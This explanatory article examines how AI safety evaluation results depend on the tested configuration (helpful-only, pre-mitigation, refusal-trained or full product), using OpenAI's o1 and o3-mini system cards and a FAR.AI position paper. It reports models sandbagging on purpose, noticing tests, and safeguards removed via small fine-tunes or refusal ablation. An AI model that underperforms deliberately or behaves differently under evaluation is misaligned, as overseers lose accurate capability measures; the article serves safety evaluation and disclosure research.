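# Disclosing whether AI safety results come from helpful-only, pre-mitigation or safeguarded models

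## Why one model can have several safety scores

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their models for dangerous abilities and publish many of the results. They usually test more than one version of the same model. One version attempts almost any request, however harmful. Another declines harmful requests, and the version the public uses often has further filters around it. These versions can get very different scores on the same test, so readers need to know which version was tested to interpret a result.

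Most published results appear in a system card (also called a model card or model report), which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, risks and safety tests. Many of the tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as planning the production of a known pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Some measure uplift, which is how much better a person can do a task with the model than without it. Every such score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability by prompting, tools or further training. It also depends on safeguards, which are all the measures meant to prevent harmful use, whether the developer trained them into the model or added them around it.

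A safety test evaluates a configuration, which consists of the model's weights and the safeguards, system prompt and product features active during the test. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds.

### From raw weights to a product

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called snapshots or checkpoints.

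Some safety work can already happen at this stage, through filtering the training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists filtering among the measures that its members, large AI developers, use or study. A model trained without detailed material on weapons has less knowledge to draw on. But the Forum cautions that much of the relevant science also has good uses, that a model may piece together what the filter removed, and that a user can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt or through further training.

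After pretraining, the developer teaches the model to behave as an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding answers that human or AI judges prefer. This stage includes refusal training, which Anthropic calls harmlessness training and which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods change surface behavior but leave the underlying abilities unchanged. Experiments on models with downloadable weights support this. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) removed the safeguards from models of several sizes, in one variant by training them on just 51 harmful examples. The models then complied with far more of the dangerous requests, and their answers stayed about as accurate. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organization FAR.AI, uses the term "safety gap" for the difference between what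 a model will refuse and what it can do without safeguards.

Refusal is also less binary than it used to be. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training models to give the most useful answer that stays within safety limits, with cautions and safe alternatives, where an older model would have refused. A grader who sorts answers into "complied" and "refused" will find many that fit neither category.

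A system prompt, the text instructions that a product places before the user's first message, can also change a safety score while the weights stay the same. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when the system prompt contained a refusal policy. In July 2026, Anthropic similarly found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt.

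Classifiers are models or probes outside the main model that screen its inputs, outputs or internal activations (the intermediate values it computes) and can block a response. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two that work in sequence. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but Fable is for the general public and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, is for vetted users. On Fable, a probe that uses little compute screens the model's activations on all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cyberattacks to a trained language model. The results from the probe and the language model together determine whether to block the response.

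When a request to Fable 5.1 is blocked, most interfaces fall back to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing the request. Because the classifiers consistently flag the cyber tests, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them, and it publishes no separate cyber capability scores for Fable. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on a test built around known flaws in the Firefox 147 browser. A reader who saw only the product scores would conclude that the new weights had brought no advance in hacking.

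Account checks form the outermost layer. A developer can check who a user is and loosen or tighten the other layers accordingly. Anthropic relaxes its life-science safeguards for organizations that it has vetted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to set a more conservative refusal boundary for users flagged as potentially high-risk. This safeguard is trained into the weights but depends on the account, so two testers with the same snapshot and the same prompts could get different scores.

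A business customer can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customer's own data. This creates a new configuration even when the data are harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that 84 of 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data complied with harmful requests at a rate at least 10 percentage points higher than their starting models did. The main recipe used only 1,600 examples. But in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, researchers in the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programs trained models on benign data as a control, and harmful compliance stayed low. A developer's published refusal rate may therefore not hold for a customer's fine-tuned version, and only a new test can show whether it does.

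### Making a helpful-only model

If a model refuses to help with a dangerous procedure, the tester can't tell whether it could have helped. Developers therefore test a helpful-only model, a variant trained to comply with all requests, with refusal training omitted or removed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists keeping such "low-refusal" models among common good practices. The Forum's reason is that safety training masks abilities that even people with few resources could reach through basic fine-tuning or a jailbreak (an input or procedure that gets a safeguarded model to do what its safeguards should prevent).

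A team can make a helpful-only model by starting from the finished, safety-trained model and training the refusals away. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* did this by training the model on examples of compliance with harmful prompts, then rewarding it for complying, with math problems mixed in to preserve its general ability. A team can also start from the base model and teach it to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. A third method, refusal ablation, works on models with open weights. It suppresses the internal pattern that drives refusal and leaves the rest of the model largely unchanged.

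Many reports use the terms pre-mitigation and post-mitigation, meaning before and after the developer applies safety measures, but they differ in which measures they count, as OpenAI's o1 system card will show. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, define a pre-mitigation model as one with no safety mitigations, which refuses nothing. They add that a developer may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time. If so, no snapshot taken during training is both a capable assistant and free of refusal training, because the early ones are poor at following instructions and the later ones have already learned to decline. The developer then has to build a helpful-only model deliberately instead of using a snapshot from before the safety work began.

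Going back to the base model may not help either. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that adding safety measures earlier in pretraining left the model more willing to answer harmless requests, which gives developers a practical reason to begin early. OpenAI traces part of GPT-6 Astra's improved alignment to the composition of its pretraining data. When the fellowship researchers trained open base models only on benign math transcripts, some of the resulting assistants still often refused harmful queries, although the experiment had not taught them to.

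Helpful-only models are also imperfect instruments because their training does not always remove refusals and can have side effects. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes refused harmful prompts. Jinx, a public helpful-only version of a Qwen model, suggested crimes to users and expressed a wish for world domination. On arithmetic problems, the helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, much more often than the ordinary version when its instructions gave it a goal that a high score would obstruct. Refusals and sandbagging lower capability scores. Because the training can also change a model's character, a helpful-only model is poor evidence of how the released model behaves when users ask for nothing harmful.

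### Which configuration answers which question

No single version of the model suits every purpose, so the table pairs five questions about risk with the version that suits each. The third column shows how the test score relates to the true answer. A lower bound means that the true answer is at least as bad as the score indicates, within the range of tasks tested.

| Risk question | Configuration to test | What the score gives | Why |
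|---|---|---|---|
| What could the model do if every safeguard failed or someone stole the weights? | Helpful-only model, with strong elicitation and further training where a thief could afford it | Lower bound | People with the weights can go on improving prompts, tools and training after the test ends |
| What can an ordinary user get? | The full product on a standard account, with all safeguards on and no attempt to get around them | Neither | It is an estimate, and the test requests may be harsher or milder than real ones |
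| What can a determined attacker get? | The full product, with skilled testers trying to defeat its safeguards | Lower bound | Testers cannot find every jailbreak |
| What does the model do on its own initiative? | The final refusal-trained snapshot, with the system prompt and tools it will have in use | Neither | The model may act differently when it recognizes a test, and rare behavior may not appear |
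| What can trusted users with fewer restrictions get? | The same weights with the relaxed safeguards that those users have | Lower bound | Experts with their own tools and months of practice may get more than the testers did |

The entry in the second row is "neither" because a failure rate from OpenAI's main set of harmful-request tests overstates how often the model fails in typical conversations, yet the set could still miss some kinds of request. OpenAI builds the set from cases that its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

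Testing what a model does on its own initiative poses a different difficulty. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI amended it to stress that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The amendment also said readers should weigh the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness, the model's tendency to notice that it is in a test. More trials of the same kind would not remove that problem.

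No row gives an upper bound, which is what people most need when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, separates measuring the full extent of a model's abilities from judging how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place. For the first task, it treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, accepts that evaluations deliver a lower bound but objects that their whole purpose is to bound the danger from above.

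The objection is fair, and the answers to it rely more on judgment than on measurement. A developer can add a margin to the score. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for better elicitation techniques, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. For a model that sandbags, OpenAI allows a conservative upper bound on what it would have scored had it tried. The helpful-only result can also serve as a rough ceiling for the attacker in the third row, because someone who defeats every safeguard still can't get more out of the model than its weights can do. That reasoning holds only if the elicitation was at least as good as the attacker's and the helpful-only training did not leave refusals behind or damage the model's abilities.

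### A worked example with invented numbers

In this invented example, a developer writes 100 harmful tasks and runs three configurations of one new model on them. The helpful-only model completes 60 tasks. The refusal-trained model, without classifiers, completes 12. The full product, with classifiers on, completes 1. The system card reports only "harmful task completion: 12%".

The 12% score could be read in two ways. One reader could take it as a measure of ability and conclude that the model is weak, since it fails at 88 tasks out of 100. Another could assume that the model is capable, take the score as a measure of its safeguards, and be alarmed because they should have blocked every task.

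A simple formula shows why. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* estimates a model's effective dangerous capability as compliance multiplied by accuracy: the share of requests that the model attempts, times the share of its attempts that are right. The helpful-only model attempts everything, so its score is 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60. If refusal training leaves accuracy alone, the refusal-trained model must be attempting 20 tasks in 100, because 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. A much less capable model that never refuses would arrive at the same place by another route: 1.00 × 0.12 = 0.12. A thief who stole the first model's weights and stripped out the refusals could complete 60 of the tasks. The second model would give the thief 12. (The formula assumes that the model would do equally well on the tasks it refuses and the tasks it attempts. If it refuses mainly the hardest ones, the split comes out differently.)

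The product's score of 1 reflects the effect of the classifiers, which stopped 11 of the 12 completions that got past refusal training. Because a weak model with no safeguards could also score 1, the score adds almost no information about the model's ability.

The predecessor's system card reported a helpful-only score of 45 on the same tasks. The new model's helpful-only score is 60, a third higher. A reader who instead compares the 45 with the new model's 12 sees a fall of 33 points and may infer that the developer has made a less dangerous model, but that fall comes entirely from the change in configuration between the two cards.

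This mistake can affect decisions about whether to release a model. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a developer can establish that a new model poses acceptable risk by showing that it is less capable than an older model already judged safe without safeguards. A developer comparing the scores of 12 and 45 would wrongly conclude that the new model passes. The Forum advises comparing models at similar stages of development and checking whether a low score reflects refusals or sandbagging before treating it as a lack of capability.

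Safeguards mask capability in real data too. With safeguards in place, most of the models in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* scored below 0.05 on effective capability in biology. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which complied with more of the harmful requests even then. With the safeguards removed, scores rose with model size. Someone who saw only the safeguarded results would have missed much of that increase.

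### What a full label states

To prevent these misreadings, a label has to state which snapshot the testers used, which safeguards were on, and whether anyone tried to defeat them.

The snapshot matters because training continues during testing, and an early snapshot can be weaker than the released model. Some developers are exploring tests on a nearby snapshot, followed by automatic checks that later training has not changed the model too much. The Frontier Model Forum considers these techniques not yet reliable. Even a careful report can be unclear about which snapshot produced a score. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the summary of the catastrophic-risk section states that all evaluations "in this section" used the final snapshot. Two pages later, Anthropic explains that several of the biology scores come from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot.

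The phrase "no safeguards" is too vague on its own. Anthropic uses it in that card for the helpful-only version and, in the next paragraph, for Mythos 5.1. Yet Mythos 5.1 has been through refusal training and refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so for that model the phrase must mean that the added, domain-specific safeguards were off. The helpful-only version and Mythos 5.1 without those added safeguards correspond to the 60 and the 12 in the invented example. OpenAI is more precise about its jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra, saying that they target the main model without the safeguards used in production and so measure "only one layer" of the defenses. A complete entry would cover each layer separately, from refusal training to the type of account.

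The remaining item, whether anyone tried to defeat the safeguards, can change a score even when the snapshot and the safeguards stay the same. Suppose skilled testers spend a week on jailbreaks and raise the invented product's score from 1 to 25. Both scores are correct, because they describe polite use and attack respectively. The label should also state how much effort the testers made. OpenAI reports one of its jailbreak tests as a function of the attacker's budget, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of at least one success.

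Without these details, a low score has at least three possible explanations. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), sets them out: the model may lack the ability, the testers may have done too little to bring it out, or safeguards may have held the score down without anyone testing them hard enough. For the invented model, replacing the bare "12%" with this sentence would prevent much of the confusion: "The final snapshot, with refusal training in place, no system prompt, classifiers off and no jailbreaks attempted, scored 12 of 100; the helpful-only version of the same snapshot scored 60 of 100."

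## OpenAI's o1 system card: results before and after mitigations

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, adopted in December 2023, set a policy of running the same dangerous-capability evaluations on two versions of each model, one without safety measures and one with them. It covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous action by models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For each, OpenAI would rate the model low, medium, high or critical, both before and after mitigations. A year later, the company published the system card for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, with results for both versions.

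### Two ratings for each risk

The two ratings served different purposes. OpenAI used the pre-mitigation rating to decide how heavily to guard the weights and which safety measures to develop. Its testers would look for the "worst known case" using both base models with carefully written prompts and models fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse.

OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation rating was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. OpenAI could therefore deploy a model that rated high on biological weapons before mitigations and medium after them, provided the company also tightened its security against theft.

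A model may be rated medium after mitigations because its abilities are moderate or because safeguards limit its dangerous abilities. Readers need the pre-mitigation rating to know which is true.

The reader also needs to know what counted as a mitigation. OpenAI (2023) says in the framework's section on safety baselines that restricting a model to trusted parties could be enough to lower its rating. A rating lowered this way depends on who has access, and it would no longer hold if the company opened the model to everyone. OpenAI also intended to look for the worst known case after mitigations, so a score based only on polite requests would not meet that aim.

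### What the labels meant for o1

In the o1 card, OpenAI (2024) calls research models that it does not release "Pre-Mitigation". These models had different post-training (the training after pretraining) and lack the launched model's additional safety training. Unless OpenAI notes otherwise, "o1" on its own means the post-mitigation model, which has that safety training.

OpenAI's definitions of "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" leave out some of the mitigations it lists for o1. One of those is filtering harmful training data, but the definition of a pre-mitigation model mentions only post-training, so the pre-mitigation o1 probably learned from the same filtered data as the released one. OpenAI also lists moderation classifiers and monitoring. Because the definition of a post-mitigation model mentions only safety training, the post-mitigation scores seem to describe the refusal-trained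 model without ChatGPT's filters. In the previous section's invented example, the two versions correspond to the scores of 60 and 12, not to the full product's score of 1.

The pre-mitigation model may not have fully complied with harmful requests either. In an appendix, OpenAI gives results from its standard refusal test, which measures how often a model avoids unsafe output in response to such requests. The pre-mitigation o1 scored between 0.96 and 1.00 in all twelve categories, and the post-mitigation o1 between 0.98 and 1.00. For o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released in September 2024, the pre-mitigation score was as low as 0.57 in one category, closer to what one would expect from a model without refusal training.

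A score of 0.96 or more is strange for a model that was supposed to represent the worst case, even if helpful-only models sometimes refuse, but it may have an innocent explanation. The test gives credit for harmless answers as well as refusals, and a model can answer a harmful request so vaguely that the grader finds nothing unsafe. OpenAI may also have used a different pre-mitigation snapshot for this test. On long questions about creating biological threats, the pre-mitigation o1 did give substantive answers, while the post-mitigation version consistently refused at certain stages.

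OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews test results, rated the pre-mitigation o1 medium for persuasion and CBRN and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. It gave the post-mitigation model the same ratings, "to err on the side of caution". The deployment rule had no effect in this case because a model rated medium without mitigations already passes. OpenAI could therefore have released the pre-mitigation model under the framework as written.

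However, refusals lowered the rating for one part of the CBRN category. Nine experts on radiological and nuclear weapons held 42 conversations with a pre-mitigation model. Their final ratings were low risk for 32 conversations and medium for 10. The post-mitigation model refused all the prompts that had drawn a medium or high rating, and OpenAI rated the model's ability to help with such weapons low. OpenAI reports no attempt to rephrase these prompts or get around the refusals. The low rating therefore shows that the model refused a known set of prompts, but gives little information about how it would respond to a determined attacker.

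### The scores side by side

The table shows results from tests of chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking ability. A dash means OpenAI's written discussion gives no figure for that version.

| Test | o1 pre-mitigation | o1 post-mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended (repairing faulty lab protocols) | 6 points above GPT-4o | 8 points above GPT-4o |
| BioLP-Bench (similar, with short answers) | 33–34% | 33–34% |
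| Tacit knowledge of biological threats, multiple choice | between 57% and 80% | between 57% and 80% |
| Finding an Ebola genome file online | 83% | 83% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments, with images | – | 59% |
| Answers judged more accurate than an expert's | 75% | no overall figure, because of refusals |
| Designing new chemical or biological threats, 34 scenarios | 22 medium risk, 12 low | – |
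| Radiological and nuclear expert knowledge | about the same as post-mitigation | 70% |
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | – | 46% |
| Hacking challenges, college level | – | 13% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | – | 13% |

Safety training made the most difference on questions that were openly about weapons. In one study, 46 biology experts compared the models' answers to questions about making biological threats with those of human experts. The pre-mitigation o1 won 75% of the comparisons on accuracy, 69% on ease of understanding and 80% on ease of carrying out the procedure in a lab. OpenAI gives no overall win rate for the post-mitigation models because they refused at some stages. In a test of political persuasion, the pre-mitigation o1 won 47.1% of comparisons with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI left the post-mitigation version out of this test because it refused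 to write the messages.

The pre-mitigation and post-mitigation models score almost the same on questions that look like ordinary science. Each ProtocolQA question, for example, presents a published lab procedure with an error inserted, describes the failed result and asks for a fix. A model is unlikely to refuse such a question, so both scores measure roughly the same ability. Publishing both helps check the testing but shows almost nothing about how well the safeguards work.

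The hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI gave the model 12 attempts at each challenge and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. It rated both the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation models low risk for cybersecurity, but its discussion reports only the post-mitigation scores, so readers can't tell from it whether safety training lowered the model's scores.

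In two other places, the card doesn't make clear which version of o1 produced the results. Six biology experts spent a week answering questions about biological threats with help from "o1", and all six found it significantly useful. By the card's convention, "o1" should mean the post-mitigation model, but OpenAI reports elsewhere that this version refused some questions of this kind. The experts may have used the pre-mitigation model, which the public doesn't have access to, or the released model may have helped them more than its refusals suggest. In a chart of autonomous computer tasks, OpenAI plots whichever version of o1 did better, "for ease of visualization". This is a sensible way to estimate maximum ability, but readers can't tell from the chart what the released model can do.

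### When the safeguarded model scores higher

On two of the chemical and biological tests in the o1 system card, a post-mitigation model scored higher than its pre-mitigation version. On ProtocolQA, o1 scored two points higher after mitigations. On the Ebola task, where an agent must find a named strain's genome in a public database and report its first 60 letters, o1-preview scored 0% before mitigations and 100% after.

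If the pre-mitigation model's scores show the most that the weights can do, they should not be lower than the post-mitigation model's. Bowen and colleagues expect a pre-mitigation model to be at least about as capable as the post-mitigation one on subjects where neither refuses. When it scores clearly lower, there is a problem with the model or the test, or the difference is noise.

Noise is enough to explain the two-point gap between the two versions of o1 on ProtocolQA. The test has 108 questions, so the gap amounts to about two questions. For a model with a true pass rate of 30%, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 108), or about 4.4 points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 6 points. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both versions answered the same questions, but a two-point gap is still unremarkable.

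The Ebola gap looks far too large to be noise, but the scoring method may exaggerate it. OpenAI labels the column "pass@10", which normally means the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Under that definition, a model that makes exactly ten attempts scores 100% if it succeeds even once and 0% otherwise. OpenAI describes the figures as success rates over ten attempts, but o1's 83% can't come from ten attempts under either definition, so it is unclear how many attempts produced each figure. The gap also disappeared in the next model, since both versions of o1 scored 83%.

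Scores on several tests count against another possibility, that the training that makes a model comply also damages its general ability. The two versions of o1 scored alike on BioLP-Bench and on a set of reasoning puzzles from trading firms. With ten attempts at each of 75 machine-learning competitions, the pre-mitigation o1 won at least a bronze medal in about 27% of them and the post-mitigation version in about 24%. The evidence from o3-mini, a smaller model released the following month, is stronger. On a general knowledge exam in 14 languages, its pre-mitigation version scored within one point of the released model in every language, and higher in eight of them. The training could still have damaged a few specific skills.

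The two versions may also come from different points in training. OpenAI says that the pre-mitigation models had different post-training, but does not say which snapshot they started from or how much other training they missed. Such differences can affect scores a lot. For example, OpenAI says o1 scored lower than o1-preview on hacking largely because o1-preview was better at following instructions. A pre-mitigation model with less practice at following instructions or using tools could fail an agent task such as the Ebola search even if it had the relevant knowledge. This and the scoring method seem the most plausible explanations for the Ebola result, but the published information is not enough to distinguish between them.

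A reader who wants to know what a model could do can take the higher of the two scores as a lower bound. If the post-mitigation model finds the genome file, its weights are capable of finding it, regardless of how a research version did. A score is not guaranteed to be the maximum just because it is labelled pre-mitigation.

### Which o1 did OpenAI test?

Soon after the release, readers noticed that o1 did worse than o1-preview on several of OpenAI's tests. On the college-level hacking challenges, for example, o1 solved 13% and o1-preview 25%. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon explained on social media that OpenAI had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well than the released model. Roon was "not entirely sure" why the company had not communicated this better.

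In December 2024, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had largely not tested the model the card was named after. The tests were meant to check for dangerous abilities before release, and OpenAI itself said the released model was better than the one in the card. Mowshowitz also complained that the card did not cover o1 pro, a stronger version. He asked OpenAI on December 11 which results applied to the released models, and two days later he had received no substantive answer.

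OpenAI (2024) had partly disclosed this in the original card of December 5, in one sentence on the fifteenth page that described the model in the preparedness section as "a near-final, post-mitigation model". The card called the model "o1" everywhere else, and did not explain how the near-final model differed from the released one or which other tests had used it.

On December 19, OpenAI added a section to the card that names two checkpoints. OpenAI ran its own refusal, jailbreak, chain-of-thought safety and multilingual tests on the version released on December 5. It ran the preparedness tests and the external red teaming, in which outside experts look for harmful behavior, on an earlier, near-final checkpoint. The label "o1" therefore refers to the released version in the refusal tables and to the earlier checkpoint in the weapons and hacking results. OpenAI states that the card does not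 cover another improved version of o1, which it launched on December 17.

Mowshowitz was thus right about the preparedness tests, which matter most for decisions about severe risks, but wrong about the refusal tests. Those used the released model, though OpenAI had not yet said so when he wrote. He also presumed that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, had used the final o1, although OpenAI had already stated in the original card that METR used an earlier checkpoint.

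OpenAI argues that the results from the near-final version of o1 still apply to the released version because the two share a base model and the later training brought only incremental improvements in following instructions and formats. But OpenAI had attributed o1's low hacking scores to weaker instruction-following, which is the skill the later training improved. The card gives no preparedness score for the released version, so readers can't tell how much this training affected the hacking scores.

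METR's results suggest that such details can matter more than "incremental" implies. With a simple scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps), o1 seemed to do worse than a model that was already public. After METR adapted the scaffold, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours per task. METR estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for instance because the model used the tools incorrectly. A snapshot that follows instructions better would presumably avoid some of those failures.

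Mowshowitz suspected that proper testing might have raised the cybersecurity or autonomy rating from low to medium, and said a high rating would surprise him. The framework allowed medium-risk models to be deployed, so a medium rating would not have blocked the release. The more serious concern is that testing an older snapshot with weak elicitation could lead a company to release a later model, near the boundary between medium and high, that its own rules prohibit.

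### The same labels on o3-mini

The o3-mini card, published on January 31, 2025, uses the same two labels and defines them better. OpenAI (2025) describes its pre-mitigation models as "actively post-trained to be helpful", so that they answer even when the answer would be unsafe. In the o1 card, OpenAI had defined these models mainly by the safety training they lacked. Under the new definition, a pre-mitigation model is a helpful-only model that OpenAI builds on purpose.

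Even so, the training did not remove all caution. On OpenAI's harder refusal test, the pre-mitigation o3-mini avoided unsafe output in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the category, compared with 88% to 93% for the released model. The pre-mitigation version answered 99% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), compared with 88% for the released model.

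Using a web browser, the pre-mitigation o3-mini scored 92% on a task that involved ordering DNA from a supplier, and the post-mitigation version scored 0%. A reader who saw only the post-mitigation score could easily conclude that o3-mini was unable to order DNA. But both versions scored 92% on the Ebola search with the same browser, so the released model could use the tool. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but a refusal is more likely than a lack of skill.

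Other pairs differ by less, and not always in the same direction. On multiple-choice questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, the pre-mitigation model scored 68%, while the released model scored below 63%, the 80th percentile of PhD experts. On ProtocolQA, the released model again scored higher, at 23% compared with 18% before mitigations. This second reversal on the same 108 questions makes chance a slightly less plausible explanation for the o1 result, but chance could still produce a gap of about five questions.

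Near the start of this card, OpenAI also states that outside red teamers and two persuasion studies used a near-final checkpoint and that all other tests used the final one. This answers much of the complaint about o1, but OpenAI does not mention an exception until 26 pages later. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, o3-mini scored 61% in a run that used a non-final checkpoint and OpenAI's internal tools. The launch version scored 39% with a simpler public scaffold. OpenAI cited performance on this benchmark as the reason for rating o3-mini medium on autonomy, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI describes the difference between the checkpoints as slight, but because the scaffold also changed, outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed to the 22-point difference.

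"Pre-mitigation" has a different meaning in one table of OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*. The table compares pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions of a web-browsing agent on a test of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside text hijack the agent. The mitigations include new safety training and system-level limits, such as preventing the agent from opening web addresses it has made up. Here a "pre-mitigation" agent lacks defenses against being tricked by a third party, but it may or may not refuse to help its own user with a weapon.

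### From paired ratings to separate reports

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework and dropped the paired ratings. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI now uses a Capabilities Report to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold at which it poses risks, and a Safeguards Report to explain how the protections work and how the company has verified them. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, judges the remaining risk and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

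The new scheme fixes a weakness in the old method, which let refusals lower a rating, as they did for o1 on radiological and nuclear weapons. Refusals no longer count as a lack of capability, and safeguards need their own supporting evidence. For a model whose weights anyone can download, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, safeguards outside the weights offer little protection, so the argument that the model is safe depends mostly on the judgment of its capability.

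Readers can no longer compare the two versions directly. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to run the same tests on both, and the difference between the scores was a rough measure of what safety training achieved. The comparison could also show that something was wrong with a model. If OpenAI had published only one version's ProtocolQA or Ebola score, outsiders would not have known that the pre-mitigation model sometimes did worse. When one test measures capability and a different one measures safeguards, a faulty helpful-only model is harder to spot.

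The labels "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" would no longer be enough for OpenAI's newest models. For GPT-6 Astra, "post-mitigation" could mean refusal training alone, the full set of production safeguards, or the stricter refusals for flagged accounts. OpenAI's statement that its jailbreak tests left out the production safeguards is more informative than anything in the o1 card about whether the moderation classifiers were on, but it applies only to those tests. Readers have to look for a similar statement beside each capability score. Results from outside testers also need their own label. For example, the UK AI Security Institute ran its hacking tests of Astra with safeguards off.

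## FAR.AI's 2025 argument for reporting both kinds of result

In March 2025, four researchers at FAR.AI, Dillon Bowen, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski, Adam Gleave and Chris Cundy, argued in a position paper that all leading AI developers should report safety results from before and after mitigations. They cited OpenAI's o1 system card as the good example. A month later, OpenAI stopped giving paired ratings for models before and after mitigations.

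*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on best practices, had already recommended that developers test helpful-only models with no filters running while the models answer. Bowen and colleagues go further and argue that neither pre-mitigation nor post-mitigation results are enough on their own for decisions about release, access or security.

### Four combinations of ability and refusal

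Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) sort models by how dangerous their abilities are before mitigations and how often they comply with dangerous requests once mitigations are in place. They apply this scheme to four models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the paper from July 2025.

| Ability before mitigations | Mostly refuses after mitigations | Often complies after mitigations |
|---|---|---|
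| Low | Broad access may be safe (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | Weak ability limits the harm for now, but the safeguards may not be good enough for a more capable successor (no example) |
| High | Release through an interface the developer controls, with the weights kept secure (o1) | Needs stronger safeguards (GPT-4o) |

A capable model that refuses reliably is acceptable only while its safeguards stay in place, and a thief or a customer with fine-tuning access might remove them. Theft matters much less for a model with little dangerous knowledge.

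### The chemistry experiment

The researchers had no access to pre-mitigation versions of the four commercial models, so they estimated ability from the released ones. They used WMDP-Chem (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons. The questions are meant to test potentially dangerous knowledge while looking harmless enough for a safeguarded model to answer.

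To measure compliance, the researchers turned questions from the same set into open-ended requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. They tested the models on 39 such requests judged unsafe.

| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Compliance with unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
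| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1's accuracy scores were similar to GPT-4o's, while its compliance rates were similar to those of Claude and Gemini, which had considerably less chemistry knowledge. Readers need both numbers to distinguish o1 from all three models, and this is the experiment's best support for publishing both.

The compliance rates are imprecise because the sample has only 39 requests. A rate of 10–15% means that a model complied about four to six times. By Wilson's method, which suits small samples, the 95% confidence interval is 36–66% for a model that complied 20 times, 7–30% for six times and 4–24% for four times. GPT-4o clearly complied more than the others, since the difference between 20 and six is about 3.6 standard errors, but the sample is too small to rank the other three.

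It also can't show that those three are below the 20% compliance limit used to sort the models. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would comply six times or fewer in about 31% of such tests. The limit for accuracy was 60%, and Claude's 55% is only two standard errors below it. If the researchers had set that limit at 50%, Claude would have been grouped with o1, and the advice would have changed from possible broad access to controlled access with guarded weights. Bowen and colleagues call both limits arbitrary and describe the exercise as "not a formal safety evaluation", so each model's placement is only an illustration.

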